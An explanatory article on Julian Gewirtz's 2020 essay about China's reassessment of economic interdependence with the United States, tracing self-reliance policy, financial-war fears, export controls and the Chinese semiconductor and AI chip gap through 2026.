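# Julian Gewirtz on China's reassessment of interdependence and technological self-reliance

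## Gewirtz's 2020 essay and its three-part account of interdependence

*The Chinese Reassessment of Interdependence* is an essay by the American historian Julian Gewirtz (2020) about how China's leaders, and the officials and scholars around them, changed their minds about economic ties with the United States. China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, published it on June 1, 2020, when the pandemic had halted much of world trade and some American officials wanted to bring supply chains home. Gewirtz argues that Chinese leaders had long valued the ties mainly as a source of growth and technology. By 2020, in his account, they gave far more weight to the danger of depending on the United States and to how China could use other countries' dependence on it. He covers trade, finance, technology and education together. He mentions semiconductor firms only in passing and does not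 discuss artificial intelligence.

Interdependence here means that two economies rely on each other, often unequally, for trade, technology, money or skills. Decoupling means deliberately cutting the economic and technological ties between the United States and China. A chokepoint is a good, technology or service that one country controls so fully that it can hurt others by withholding it. Gewirtz found the American debate on decoupling "curiously devoid of the views of the Chinese side of the couple". He thought those views mattered because two economies are kept together not only by trade and investment but also by each side's belief that the arrangement is harmless or at least tolerable. If that belief goes, governments may start to dismantle ties that are still profitable.

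### The author

Gewirtz came to the subject from studying China's reform era, the decades after Mao Zedong's death in 1976 when the Communist Party opened the economy to foreign trade and investment. He finished a doctorate at Oxford in 2018. His first book, *Unlikely Partners* (2017), is about Chinese reformers and the Western economists they consulted. When the essay appeared, he was an Academy Scholar at Harvard's Weatherhead Center for International Affairs and midway through a fellowship on Chinese technology policy. The project description, the Wilson Center's *Catch Up and Surpass*, is named after the party's long-standing aim of matching and then overtaking the leading technological powers (*ganchao*), and stresses how much of today's policy continues older habits. In the essay, Gewirtz likewise traces an idea's history before he says what is new in it.

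He had already worked in the Energy Department under President Obama, and he returned to government under President Biden. The Center on Global Energy Policy's biography, *Julian Gewirtz*, lists his posts under Biden as director for China at the National Security Council, where he led work on technology competition with China; deputy China coordinator at the State Department; adviser to the principal deputy national security adviser; and senior director for China and Taiwan affairs, in charge of the White House team that coordinated China policy. He is now a senior research scholar at Columbia University. The essay predates his posts under Biden, so it draws on his reading of Chinese sources as a scholar, not on inside knowledge of the policies he later helped run.

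### How unequal ties become power

Two countries that trade with each other both gain, and both lose if the trade stops, but the one that would lose less has power over the other. If one can find another supplier within weeks and the other would need years, the first can credibly threaten to stop trading. This ability to influence another country is called leverage. The volume of trade is a poor guide to leverage, since a country can import clothing worth billions without being very vulnerable, while a factory may have to stop production because it can't get one cheap component that nobody else makes.

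Networks add a second source of inequality. A bank gains most by joining the payments system that other banks already use, so traffic gathers at a few hubs, and a government with authority over a hub can monitor that traffic or shut somebody out. Gewirtz's example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging system that banks use for cross-border payments. SWIFT presents itself as neutral, but it disconnected sanctioned Iranian banks in 2012, when Washington and the European Union both wanted it to, and later complied with American sanctions on Iranian banks over the European Union's objections. China launched its own payments system in 2015, but it was still little used when Gewirtz wrote, as one would expect, because a rival system is of little use to a bank until its partners join too. China's economic size did not help much either. The country accounted for more than a quarter of the world's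 economic growth in 2018, yet its currency made up less than 2 percent of central bank reserves and about 1 percent of international payments.

This account matches the theory of "weaponized interdependence" that the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman published in 2019. They distinguish a panopticon effect, in which a state collects information from the traffic through a hub, from a chokepoint effect, in which it denies others access. Gewirtz's notion of leverage is wider, because much of the Chinese pressure he describes rests on the size of China's home market, which Beijing can close to a foreign company without controlling a hub. Farrell and Newman explain where the power comes from, while Gewirtz examines how people think and act once they believe someone else holds it. Americans were coming to believe that China held such power too. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized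 Interdependence* (2020), a Brookings collection on the theory, opens with TikTok, a Chinese-owned short-video app that had drawn the attention of the US government committee that screens foreign acquisitions for security risks.

### Growth, risk and leverage

Gewirtz organizes the essay around three dimensions that interdependence has for the Chinese leadership:

- an engine of economic growth and technological development;
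- a source of risk, because China depends on others;
- a source of leverage, because others depend on China.

One country's dependency gives another country leverage, and a single tie can have all three dimensions at once. China's holdings of US government debt grew out of its export success. They also left a large part of the national savings in the hands of a rival, and some former Chinese officials had begun to mention them as a possible weapon. Gewirtz thought that using them this way would be catastrophic for both China and the United States, which suggests that a country's nominal leverage can be much greater than the leverage it can use.

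Gewirtz argues that the balance among the three dimensions changed, from a predominant focus on growth toward more emphasis on risk and leverage. Because the dimensions "have long coexisted", as he writes, his argument is not refuted by an old speech warning against foreign dependence or a recent one in which Xi Jinping praises globalization. Cases where leaders had to choose between growth and security are a better test. Gewirtz offers no measure of the balance, but he does say that Xi wants to keep access to foreign trade and technology for as long as possible and will still bear economic costs to reduce the risks, which can be checked against Xi's later conduct. Evidence that earlier leaders gave up just as much growth for security would count against Gewirtz, as would evidence that Xi kept choosing growth whenever the two conflicted.

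A few months earlier, in *Power and Interdependence with China*, the political scientist Joseph Nye (2020) had described a related split among American observers between economists, who look at the gains both countries make from trade, and strategists, who ask which country gains more. Vice President Mike Pence took the strategists' view in 2019 when he complained that China's economy had grown more than ninefold in 17 years. Risk in Gewirtz's sense is different, because a country can outpace its rival for decades and still be exposed to a cutoff. He portrays China in roughly this way, as perhaps the greatest beneficiary of interdependence in half a century, under leaders who feel profoundly vulnerable.

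Gewirtz's figures for the scale of the US-China economic relationship date from the end of the 2010s. Since 2000 an average of 19 percent of China's exports had gone to the United States, its largest market, while about 7.1 percent of American exports went to China. American companies made an estimated $500 billion in sales in China. US exchanges listed 156 Chinese companies with a combined value above $1.2 trillion, and the Chinese government held over $1.1 trillion in US Treasuries. More than 350,000 Chinese students a year came to the United States, which benefited many universities financially.

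These numbers show that a rupture would be expensive. They are less useful for judging who would suffer more, because that depends on how quickly each side could find substitutes, and the 19 percent average hides some substitution by China in 2019. Under American tariffs, Chinese exports to the United States fell by roughly a fifth that year, but China sold enough elsewhere to keep its total exports at the 2018 level.

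### Caution before Xi

Deng Xiaoping led the opening of China's economy from the late 1970s, but he also set limits on it. Gewirtz reports that Deng and other leaders, including Jiang Zemin and Li Peng, often warned that foreign forces could overthrow the Communist Party, and argued that China must therefore not depend too much on others. The party feared that foreign ideas and money might weaken its hold on the country, so it used the internet restrictions known as the Great Firewall to block the free flow of information while China traded with the world. It also feared being cut off from something China could not make, so it pursued "indigenous innovation", meaning technology developed at home. China's use of economic leverage also predates Xi, and Gewirtz dates its first experiments with economic coercion to the late 2000s.

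Other historical work supports Gewirtz's view that China's caution about interdependence is old, and dates it much earlier. *The Resilience of Self-reliance in China* (2026) traces the idea of self-reliance to the 1930s, when Nationalists and Communists both used it and considered it compatible with foreign trade and aid. Mao said in 1935 that standing independently did not mean doing without international assistance. In 1962 Premier Zhou Enlai explained that a self-reliant China need not produce everything itself and ought to buy what it needed to develop faster. In the reform era, this caution shaped policy as well as speeches. Deng warned against large foreign debts in 1977, and his government later kept debt payments to a conservative 10 percent of export earnings. When imports surged in the mid-1980s, Beijing restricted access to foreign currency and limited the investment deals that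 some cities could sign.

This long history also makes it hard to measure change by vocabulary. If leaders have used "self-reliance" to justify policies as different as Mao's and Deng's, their using it more often is weak evidence that they are more afraid. Gewirtz's argument still holds because he claims a shift in emphasis and ties it to particular decisions. Nicholas Borst takes a similar view of the sequence in *The Economic Costs of China's Self-Reliance Drive*, a 2025 article for the same journal. He argues that the ideas were firmly in place when Xi took office and that Xi dramatically sped up the effort to act on them.

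The most striking early critic in the essay is He Xin, a government researcher who became a close adviser to Li Peng. Many countries sanctioned China after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989. From 1990, He Xin wrote several reports urging the leadership to build economic defenses against a capitalist system led by the United States. He criticized foreign investment and predicted that developed countries would feel threatened by competition from a stronger China and try to hold it down. Gewirtz remarks that many in China found this reactionary or paranoid at the time, though lately it might seem perceptive.

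He Xin was a partisan, however. The Christian Science Monitor's *China's Neoconservative Argues Against Change* (1990) profiled him that May as a defender of the hard-line government who felt vindicated after students had burned his books during the previous spring's protests. A theory of foreign hostility suited his side in the domestic dispute. For some years events also went against his theory. Foreign governments had lifted most of the sanctions by 1991, and trade boomed. His reports show that a fully worked-out case against interdependence existed in Beijing three decades before the essay. It is harder to say how many people in power found it convincing, and a historian writing in 2020 would naturally notice a pessimist whose views later events had supported.

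### What public statements can prove

Gewirtz closely reads Xi's speeches, party reports, articles in the party newspaper *People's Daily*, and what former officials and well-known scholars said at forums or published under their own names. He places the scholars and former officials on a spectrum of positions, which he calls stylized. He hedges his main conclusion, writing that many of them "appear" to have become convinced that the old form of interdependence carries intolerable risks.

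Some of the essay's sources may be propaganda. A *People's Daily* article praising Xi's thinking on security is good evidence of what the party wanted readers to believe, but much weaker evidence of what Xi feared. Scholars and retired officials can speak more freely, but they also know which opinions Xi has endorsed, and some may have started warning about dependence only once it was prudent to do so. Two features of the essay ease this concern somewhat. Several of the people Gewirtz quotes still defended close ties with the United States in public, so the pressure to conform had not made everyone take the same position. Some of the alarm also came from unlikely people, such as the former finance minister Lou Jiwei. He had favored economic integration since the 1980s, so his warning is stronger evidence than the same warning from a lifelong nationalist.

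Gewirtz's choice of whom to cite is a harder problem. He chose people for their prominence, and another reader could have chosen differently. He rarely compares a person's earlier and later statements, which a claim about changed minds would ideally require. The influence of the people he cites is also uncertain. Many Chinese specialists on the United States work in semi-official institutes and write internal papers for the leadership, and their published views may differ from their advice. There is no public record of the discussions in which Xi and his colleagues weigh growth against security, so Gewirtz infers their reasoning from speeches and policy.

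Tan et al. (2025), in *Driven to Self-Reliance*, tried to avoid the selection problem by analyzing more than half a million Chinese newspaper articles from 2005 to 2021 and a collection of policy documents. They found a shift from technological interdependence toward security-centered self-reliance, which they attribute to two shocks from the United States: Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance and the later restrictions on technology. Their study covers only technology, whereas Gewirtz also discusses finance, trade and education. It finds the same direction of change as he does without relying on anyone's choice of whom to quote. However, Chinese newspapers publish under party supervision, and analyzing more of their articles does not give access to private views.

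## Why Chinese leaders and thinkers came to see dependence as a danger

According to Gewirtz, Xi Jinping began treating China's economic ties as a security problem years before the United States did much to threaten them. American tariffs and technology bans then alarmed many former officials and scholars who had long defended those ties. Both governments thus contributed to the change, and later research differs mainly over how much each contributed.

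### Xi's "big security"

Xi's concept of "big security" (*da anquan*) extends national security beyond its usual concerns of armies, borders and espionage to the economy, technology, culture, information and social control. It explicitly covers the industries on which the rest of the economy depends. A foreign supplier of an important component therefore becomes a security matter even if its product is cheap and excellent, and officials can defend paying more for a domestic substitute as a kind of insurance.

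Xi oversaw the creation of a Central National Security Commission, a party body that he chairs, which first met on April 15, 2014. Gewirtz also counts uses of "security" in the Work Report, the policy statement that the party leader delivers at each five-yearly congress, and finds 36 in 2012 and 55 in 2017. The increase fits his argument but is weak support for it. The totals aren't adjusted for the reports' length, and the Chinese word *anquan* also means safety, so a passage about food safety or mining accidents could add to them. The commission is firmer evidence, since a leader who only wanted to sound vigilant would hardly need to set up a new body and chair it himself.

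Xi's response, as Gewirtz describes it, was to seek resilience without withdrawing from trade. He pursued it through indigenization (replacing foreign products and technology with domestic ones) and diversification (spreading purchases and sales over more countries so that no single one can cut China off). Made in China 2025, an industrial program launched in 2015, set a target of 70 percent self-sufficiency in ten core technologies within a decade. The Belt and Road Initiative, under which China finances infrastructure abroad, helped China find markets outside the United States. Both programs predate Donald Trump's presidency, so his trade war can't have caused them.

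### The tariffs and the ZTE ban

In March 2018 Trump ordered his trade officials to examine tariffs on tens of billions of dollars of Chinese goods, and his administration announced them on June 15. In April the Commerce Department barred American firms from selling to ZTE, a partly state-owned Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, for seven years. ZTE had breached an agreement with the US government over earlier sanctions violations. Gewirtz estimates that ZTE bought about a quarter of its components from the United States.

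The ban was more frightening than the tariffs. An exporter who faces a tariff can cut prices or look for other buyers, but ZTE had little use for its other components without the American ones. Tan et al. describe the loss of American semiconductors as an existential crisis for ZTE. Trump eventually lifted the ban, but that can't have been very reassuring, because a large Chinese company had nearly failed through one decision in Washington and survived through another. The United States later took similar measures against Huawei, ZTE's larger Chinese competitor.

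Gewirtz writes that these actions made Xi's old warnings "seem prescient". Soon after the first tariffs took effect, *People's Daily* praised Xi's thinking on security and called China's weakness in science and technology the "Achilles Heel" of its economy. Two years later, in *China Thinks America Is Losing* (2020), Gewirtz argued that the trade war and the technology bans had confirmed Chinese policy elites' belief that the United States wanted to keep their country down. Ryan Hass, an American specialist on China, similarly writes in *China Projects Confidence in the Face of Trump's Tariff Storm* that the new trade war in Trump's second term did not surprise Beijing and that it validated Xi's campaign for self-reliance.

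Xi already expected hostility and would take every new tariff as proof of it, so his reaction can't show how much the tariffs changed his mind. Gewirtz therefore gives much of the essay to people who had expected cooperation, whose reactions are more informative.

### Three answers to dependence

Gewirtz found more worry about dependence across the range of Chinese opinion, but little agreement on what to do about it. Some writers wanted to cut the dependence quickly. Wang Fan, then vice dean of China Foreign Affairs University, argued that China needed the United States more than the United States needed China, and that this limited the policies Beijing could adopt toward Washington. He wanted an economy less reliant on exports and imported energy, with more technology of its own. He described his goal as a more "symmetrical interdependence", which would not mean ending trade. Li Qingsi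 of Renmin University wrote more bluntly that the ZTE case had disillusioned those who hoped to develop China by relying on the United States, and that the country should return to its tradition of self-reliance.

Others thought China should use its leverage to win the trade war and afterwards build ties with friendlier countries. Jin Canrong, also at Renmin, listed a ban on rare-earth exports and China's holdings of US government debt among its sources of leverage. He thought the strongest was the presence of American companies in the Chinese market, where they had made $380 billion in 2017. He named General Motors, Apple and Procter & Gamble, and warned that Beijing could limit or end their market share.

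A third group wanted to keep the ties because both countries still gained from them. Zeng Peiyan, a former vice premier, criticized the United States but said decoupling would be a disaster for both countries and the world, since it would destroy supply chains and hold back the digital economy. Yao Yang, dean of the National School of Development at Peking University, called American companies "the glue between China and the United States" and advised Beijing to treat them as allies. He also wanted China to find more export markets, so that it would be in the majority and Washington would be isolated.

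Jin and Yao were relying on the same companies in incompatible ways. If Beijing threatened the companies' sales, as Jin suggested, they would have less reason to defend China in Washington, as Yao hoped they would. China had already lost some of their goodwill. The journalist Lingling Wei told China Leadership Monitor that China's leaders took too long to realize how badly they had alienated American business, traditionally their strongest lobby in the United States.

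In remarks summarized in Peking University's *Yao Yang* (2019), Yao also said that some people in China liked the idea of decoupling because it might force the government to spend immense sums on high-tech research. In a speech translated in the newsletter ChinaTalk's *PKU Dean on The Malice Behind Calls To Cut US-China Ties*, he went further and denied that China benefits from self-reliance strategies at all. If he was right about the motive, part of the new concern about dependence came from people who stood to profit from it, and readers of Chinese commentary can't easily tell them from people who sincerely feared dependence.

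### The fear of a "financial war"

Gewirtz's most detailed example comes from finance, and the essay reuses much of it from his December 2019 Politico article, *Look Out: Some Chinese Thinkers Are Girding for a "Financial War"*. It centers on Lou Jiwei, a former head of China's finance ministry and its sovereign wealth fund, who predicted at a Beijing forum in late 2019 that the next stage of the conflict with the United States would be a financial war. The South China Morning Post reported that he had in mind "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law against conduct abroad, and excuses for blocking particular companies, as in the bans on ZTE and Huawei.

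The arrest of Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, had made the danger concrete. Canada detained her at Vancouver airport in December 2018 at Washington's request, on charges related to alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran. Gewirtz notes that the American case relied on help from US banks. A Chinese company's dealings with a third country could expose its executives to arrest if American banks had records of the payments. In August 2019 the United States labeled China a currency manipulator, and Zhou Xiaochuan, the former head of China's central bank, called for the country to use its own currency in many more international transactions.

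Lou's change of mind is clearest in his comments on the yuan. Chinese internationalists had long wanted foreigners to use it widely, and wanted full capital account convertibility, which would let people move money freely into and out of China. Lou now called these "not safe options". The capital controls that reformers had hoped to remove had come to look like a defense, because if money can leave freely, a hostile government may be able to panic investors into pulling it out.

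China's capital controls are also part of the reason it is so hard to stop relying on the dollar. A manufacturer that loses an American supplier may find a Korean one, but a bank that loses access to dollars has no comparable currency to turn to. Most of the world's reserves are in dollars, and even China's own Belt and Road Initiative used dollars in its contracts. The yuan could compete better if China lifted its controls, but Lou had come to think that unsafe. China also needed foreign capital, partly to service its dollar debts. Lou called for independent payment systems, and Xi endorsed blockchain, a way of keeping shared digital records without a central operator, which he thought might someday weaken the dollar. Some Chinese academics admitted that replacing SWIFT might be "utterly impossible".

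In the Politico article, Gewirtz used Lou's remarks to argue against a theory popular in the Trump White House that enough American pressure would help Chinese reformers win the argument at home. Lou was the kind of reformer the theory described, but he had responded to the pressure by defending state controls. One speech can't settle the matter, but Gewirtz also cited other figures, including Huang Qifan, a former mayor of Chongqing, whose wording he said closely echoed Lou's. The similarity may mean that both men had reached the same conclusion, or that both were repeating phrases they knew to be acceptable.

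Later work supports Gewirtz's account of Chinese fears about dependence, though China had more room for maneuver than he suggests. Freymann and Heng (2025), in *The Logic of Partial RMB Internationalization*, examined two dozen commentaries by senior Chinese scholars and former officials and found a basic consensus that an American financial attack was likely in the long run if relations kept getting worse. They also warn that reform-minded economists may invoke national security to win support for liberal policies, a motive that does not fit Lou, who was arguing against liberalization. They infer a compromise strategy in which China keeps its capital controls but signs up foreign banks to yuan payment systems, so that trade could switch to yuan quickly if Washington imposed sanctions. By the summer of 2023, more of China's trade was in yuan than in dollars. Such a fallback can be useful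 even if the yuan does not rival the dollar worldwide.

It still has gaps. Freymann and Heng think that speculators could attack yuan traded outside China. CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of Countersanctions Strategies* discusses Chinese authors who say that moving reserves out of dollars doesn't help much if the other G7 countries might also seize Chinese assets.

### The pandemic as a threat and an opening

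Gewirtz finished the essay in the first months of the pandemic, when Chinese opinion was dividing again. One response was to turn inward. At a Politburo meeting on April 17, 2020, Xi stressed the potential of China's huge domestic market. The economist Yu Yongding, an adviser to the central bank, thought the turn inward might have to be permanent, because many of China's overseas markets "may have been lost forever". Others expected Washington to use the disruption as an excuse to move supply chains out of China.

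More optimistic thinkers saw a chance to make other countries depend on China. Chinese factories were reopening while much of the world was shut down. Huang Qifan, who had worried about American financial power a few months earlier, described China as a safe haven for manufacturing and wanted it to open its capital markets further. Zhang Jun, an economist at Fudan University, suggested that the world might already need China more than China needed the world.

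Gewirtz thought it was too early to say which response would prevail, and the leadership ended up adopting parts of both. In May 2020 it announced "dual circulation", a strategy of relying more on domestic demand and less on foreign supplies of strategic goods such as food, energy and advanced technology. Xi also wanted to use the size of the home market to draw foreign resources and supply chains to China.

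### What the newspapers show about timing

Tan et al. offer the best check on Gewirtz's dates. They collected 482,220 articles with "innovation", "technology" or "science and technology" in their titles from more than 650 Chinese newspapers, and measured how often two groups of terms appeared each month. One group concerned spying and cyberattack, and included "network security" and "data sovereignty", while the other concerned being cut off, and included "chokepoint" and "self-reliance". The abstract gives the number of articles as more than half a million, an error that Henry Farrell, a co-author, acknowledged in Programmable Mutter's *Why China is going it alone on technology*.

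Terms about spying rose sharply after Snowden's disclosures began in June 2013 and stayed more common afterwards. Terms about being cut off rose sharply in April 2018, the month of the ZTE ban, and spiked again in May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist. Use of "international cooperation" stopped growing in 2018 and then declined. After each shock, the worry spread beyond the specialized security newspapers where it had mostly appeared to general and economic ones, including papers written for party cadres.

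Policy changed along with the language. In 2014 Xi took charge of a new leading group on network security, and a network security law followed in 2016. When Xi presented the five-year plan that began in 2016, he connected technology with national security only once. For the next plan, he called security "a prerequisite for development".

The results for 2018 fit Gewirtz's account closely, but those for 2013 complicate it, because he presents the first phase as Xi's own initiative and Snowden plays no part in his argument. Tan et al. found no immediate change in the newspapers after Xi took power in late 2012. In March 2013 Xi was still urging officials to expand technological exchanges with foreign countries. His speeches began to dwell on network security only that August, when he cited the American surveillance programs. Xi's alarm about technology may therefore have been a reaction to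 the United States from the start.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Only about seven months separate Xi's rise from the first disclosures, and a new leader might need that long to change the official line for his own reasons. The newspaper terms also cover only part of big security, which also includes energy, finance and much else. Farrell himself calls the pattern "correlation, not causation", and adds that nobody can observe what China would have done if Washington had left ZTE and Huawei alone.

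The newspaper study also changes what a reassessment might mean. Chinese ministries had long disagreed about foreign technology. The commerce and foreign ministries tended to favor openness, while the military and the main planning agency worried more about security. A shock can end such a dispute by persuading the advocates of openness or just by weakening them, and Tan et al. concede that outsiders usually can't tell which has happened. Gewirtz assumes persuasion when he calls the former officials and scholars he studied "newly convinced". That is plausible for Lou, whose earlier views are well known, but harder to establish for the bureaucracy as a whole.

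### Self-reliance as a way of staying in the world economy

The historical study *The Resilience of Self-reliance in China* questions whether talk of self-reliance signals a retreat from interdependence at all. According to the study, Chinese leaders since the 1930s have used the term for a combination of autonomy, interdependence, and attempts to change the international economic order so that a country can have both. In 1944 the Nationalist party's newspaper welcomed the planned International Monetary Fund while insisting that economic self-reliance was a precondition for cooperating with other countries.

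In their newspaper study, Tan et al. count "self-reliance" as a term of decoupling, but Chinese leaders have often used the word to justify buying foreign technology. Its spread after 2018 shows that officials were more worried about dependence, but not that they wanted to stop trading. The declining use of "international cooperation" is better evidence of a turn inward.

The history mostly supports Gewirtz on Xi's motives. During his first term, before the ZTE ban, Xi was already calling dependence on foreign core technology China's "greatest hidden peril". In September 2018 he said that protectionism and the growing difficulty of obtaining advanced technology were forcing China onto the road of self-reliance. This evidence suggests that the fear came before the trade war, which then made it more urgent.

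Scholars disagree about how new the change was. *The Resilience of Self-reliance in China* presents Xi as the latest of several leaders who struggled to reconcile autonomy with interdependence and tried to change the world economy to suit both. Deng and his successors could leave the international order largely alone because it was serving China well. This continuity explains why Xi could change course without a new vocabulary, but self-reliance is too flexible an idea to explain by itself why policy shifted in 2014 or 2018.

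China's later conduct fits the view that self-reliance and trade are compatible. Its foreign trade reached a record $6.1 trillion in 2024, while it reduced its trade dependence on advanced industrial economies and deepened supply-chain ties with Southeast Asia. The Stockholm institute ISDP called the result "managed interdependence" in a July 2026 commentary.

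## The drive for self-reliance in semiconductors and AI

A country can expand its foreign trade and still try to stop buying particular goods abroad. Advanced chips are among the hardest of these goods for China to replace, and they are a main target of American export controls, which ban sales of certain goods and technology abroad or require government permission for them. Gewirtz had described China's technological ambitions in *Foreign Affairs* a year before the 2020 essay, but most of the evidence on their results comes from other people.

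### "Catch up and surpass"

In *China's Long March to Technological Supremacy*, Gewirtz (2019) traces Xi's technology policy to a slogan Mao borrowed from the Soviet Union. In 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that he would catch up with and surpass the United States. Mao adopted the aim as *ganchao* and, impatient to develop faster than the Soviets, launched the Great Leap Forward the next year. That campaign of forced industrialization and collectivization ended in a famine that killed tens of millions, but the party kept the goal. After Mao's death, Hua Guofeng and Deng Xiaoping tried to catch up by importing more than $15 billion of advanced technology, but this effort failed too, because of debts and careless decisions. Deng then turned to market reform, study missions abroad, and foreign companies willing to share equipment and know-how. In the same period Ren Zhengfei,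 a former army engineer, founded Huawei and began importing foreign network equipment to learn how to copy it.

Xi took up the phrase in 2013, when he said China needed an "asymmetrical strategy" to catch up and surpass. He argued that China would have to innovate at home to surpass the West, even if copying had mostly been enough to catch up. According to Gewirtz, the party made chipmaking and AI, along with bioengineering and telecommunications, test cases of whether China could do it.

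He saw a paradox in this history, because the party had pursued self-reliance mainly through foreign technology and expertise. China bought some of it, obtained some from foreign companies as a condition of joint ventures, and stole some. This is a quick way to catch up, but foreign governments can cut off access, and China has fewer suppliers to choose from as it nears the technological frontier.

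In the 2019 article, Gewirtz presented AI as one more field in which a state can gain power. He thought Chinese labs had an edge from cheap state-backed capital, excellent researchers and looser norms, and perhaps from freer experiments with data. He also warned about AI surveillance in Xinjiang. He did not link China's prospects in AI to its weakness in chips, but that link is central to the discussion of AI in *How to Win the Economic War with China* (Fishman and Gewirtz, 2025). *How to Win* treats China's need for American chips, cloud services and design software as a vulnerability that Washington could exploit. Both articles present AI as a source of national power. Neither discusses whether advanced AI might itself be dangerous, so they give no basis for attributing a view on that question to Gewirtz.

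### What the 70 percent target measured

The 70 percent target in Made in China 2025 was narrower than Gewirtz described it in 2020. According to Borst, the plan aimed to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers to less than 30 percent for essential spare parts and key materials. China could meet such a target and still rely entirely on foreign suppliers for a machine that its factories can't do without.

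Analysts often apply the 70 percent target to chips, taking it to mean that China should make 70 percent of the chips it uses. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding considers this a flawed measure because it counts chips made in China by Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, foreign companies with no commitment to Beijing's aims. Ding (2023), in *Measuring China's Technological Self-Reliance Drive*, points out that even SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had an American citizen as its founder, mostly Taiwanese engineers as its leaders and early funding from Silicon Valley. The United States would fail the same test, since in 2019 it had 11 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity but bought 25 percent of the chips. A forecast that Ding cites put China's share at only 21 percent by 2026, yet Chinese officials had raised the target to 80 percent.

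Ding concludes that analysts can use the same figures to support very different accounts of Chinese self-sufficiency. In a percentage, a chip for a washing machine also counts the same as a chip for training an AI model. It is more useful to ask what China would have to stop making if its foreign suppliers left.

The drive has been expensive. Borst cites an estimate that China spent nearly $250 billion on industrial policy in 2019, almost three times as much as the United States. Subsidies to Chinese chip firms reached 10 percent of their revenues in 2023, more than double the average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip company, went bankrupt after taking tens of billions of yuan from a state bank and state funds. In 2022 the authorities arrested its head and the head of the national chip fund that had invested in it. Xi has been willing to keep paying,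 as one would expect from Gewirtz's argument, though subsidies also survive because the companies that receive them want more.

### Huawei's foreign suppliers

In 2020 Gewirtz cited Huawei as one of his examples of successful diversification. He wrote that American attempts to cut off its supplies had largely failed because it could still buy from Samsung in South Korea and from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips to other firms' designs. He added that this "may be changing", and US sanctions ended Huawei's access to TSMC that year (Caixin Global, *Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China*, 2025).

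Washington could do this to a Taiwanese supplier because chip factories around the world use American tools, and Washington claims authority over chips made with them. A company that replaces an American supplier with a Taiwanese one is still exposed to the United States if the Taiwanese factory needs American machines. Diversification protects a buyer only when the new suppliers don't depend on the same chokepoint as the old ones. Advanced chips turned out to be like the dollar, for which Gewirtz had seen no viable substitute.

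In October 2022 the Biden administration, in which Gewirtz served, went beyond targeting individual companies and restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China as a whole. When he later describes China's dependence on American chips as a source of strength for Washington, he is also assessing his former colleagues' policy.

Huawei was still using foreign parts five years after the sanctions. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, a teardown of Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025 found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled such parts in large quantities, but it could no longer count on getting more from TSMC.

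### Chinese and American AI chips in 2026

Fishman and Gewirtz wrote in November 2025 that the United States had produced 25 times more high-end AI chips than China that year. For 2026, Epoch AI compares the two countries' leading companies, Nvidia and Huawei. It measures their computing power in H100s, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
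| AI chips, 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is about one-seventh as powerful, so its output of computing power is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. At the high end of Epoch's estimates, it would reach only 6 percent. The comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, such as Cambricon, and Nvidia's American competitors. It also leaves out software, which widens Nvidia's lead in practice. Calling Nvidia's output "American" is a simplification of the kind Ding warns about, because Nvidia relies on TSMC to manufacture its chips.

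Huawei also relies on foreign memory for part of this output. Its scarcest component is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to a processor fast enough to keep it busy. By Epoch AI's central estimate, about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips, or a third, use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Another 750,000 probably use a slower memory that China can make in quantity, and Huawei designed them for a stage of running AI models where memory speed matters less. Only about 240,000 have Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Epoch expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026, and if it then had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

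A lack of advanced chipmaking machines may hold China back for longer. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese replacements until after 2030. Until then, SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Chinese companies still rely on foreign software to design chips. The Communist Party's October 2025 proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in fields including integrated circuits, machine tools and basic software.

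### Why the gap in models is smaller

China's AI models are closer to months behind than years, though they would be years behind if domestically made computing power were all that mattered. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 2026), Ahmed put the possible lag at up to nine months.

Chinese developers have kept close partly by using foreign technology without importing it. They rent Nvidia chips in data centers outside China and use distillation, which means training a model on answers from a more capable one. Both practices repeat the paradox Gewirtz described in 2019, and both became harder in 2026.

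A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced chips, anywhere in the world, if the seller knows they will go into a data center that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives a threshold that works out to roughly 750 H100s. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips. Linked data centers count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting the work among them. Operators that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to obtain a license.

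Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its competitor Z.AI missed its planned November release of a new flagship model. One of the newspaper's sources blamed this partly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against distillation, and said the new rule could delay the model into 2027.

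These people spoke a week after the rule came into force, so they were mostly predicting its effects. The Moonshot estimate also assumes a complete cutoff, which a licensing rule may not cause. Shortages can also push engineers to be more efficient. That same week, Z.AI released a smaller model with a new design and 750 billion parameters, which the company says matches models with two to three trillion.

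### Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips

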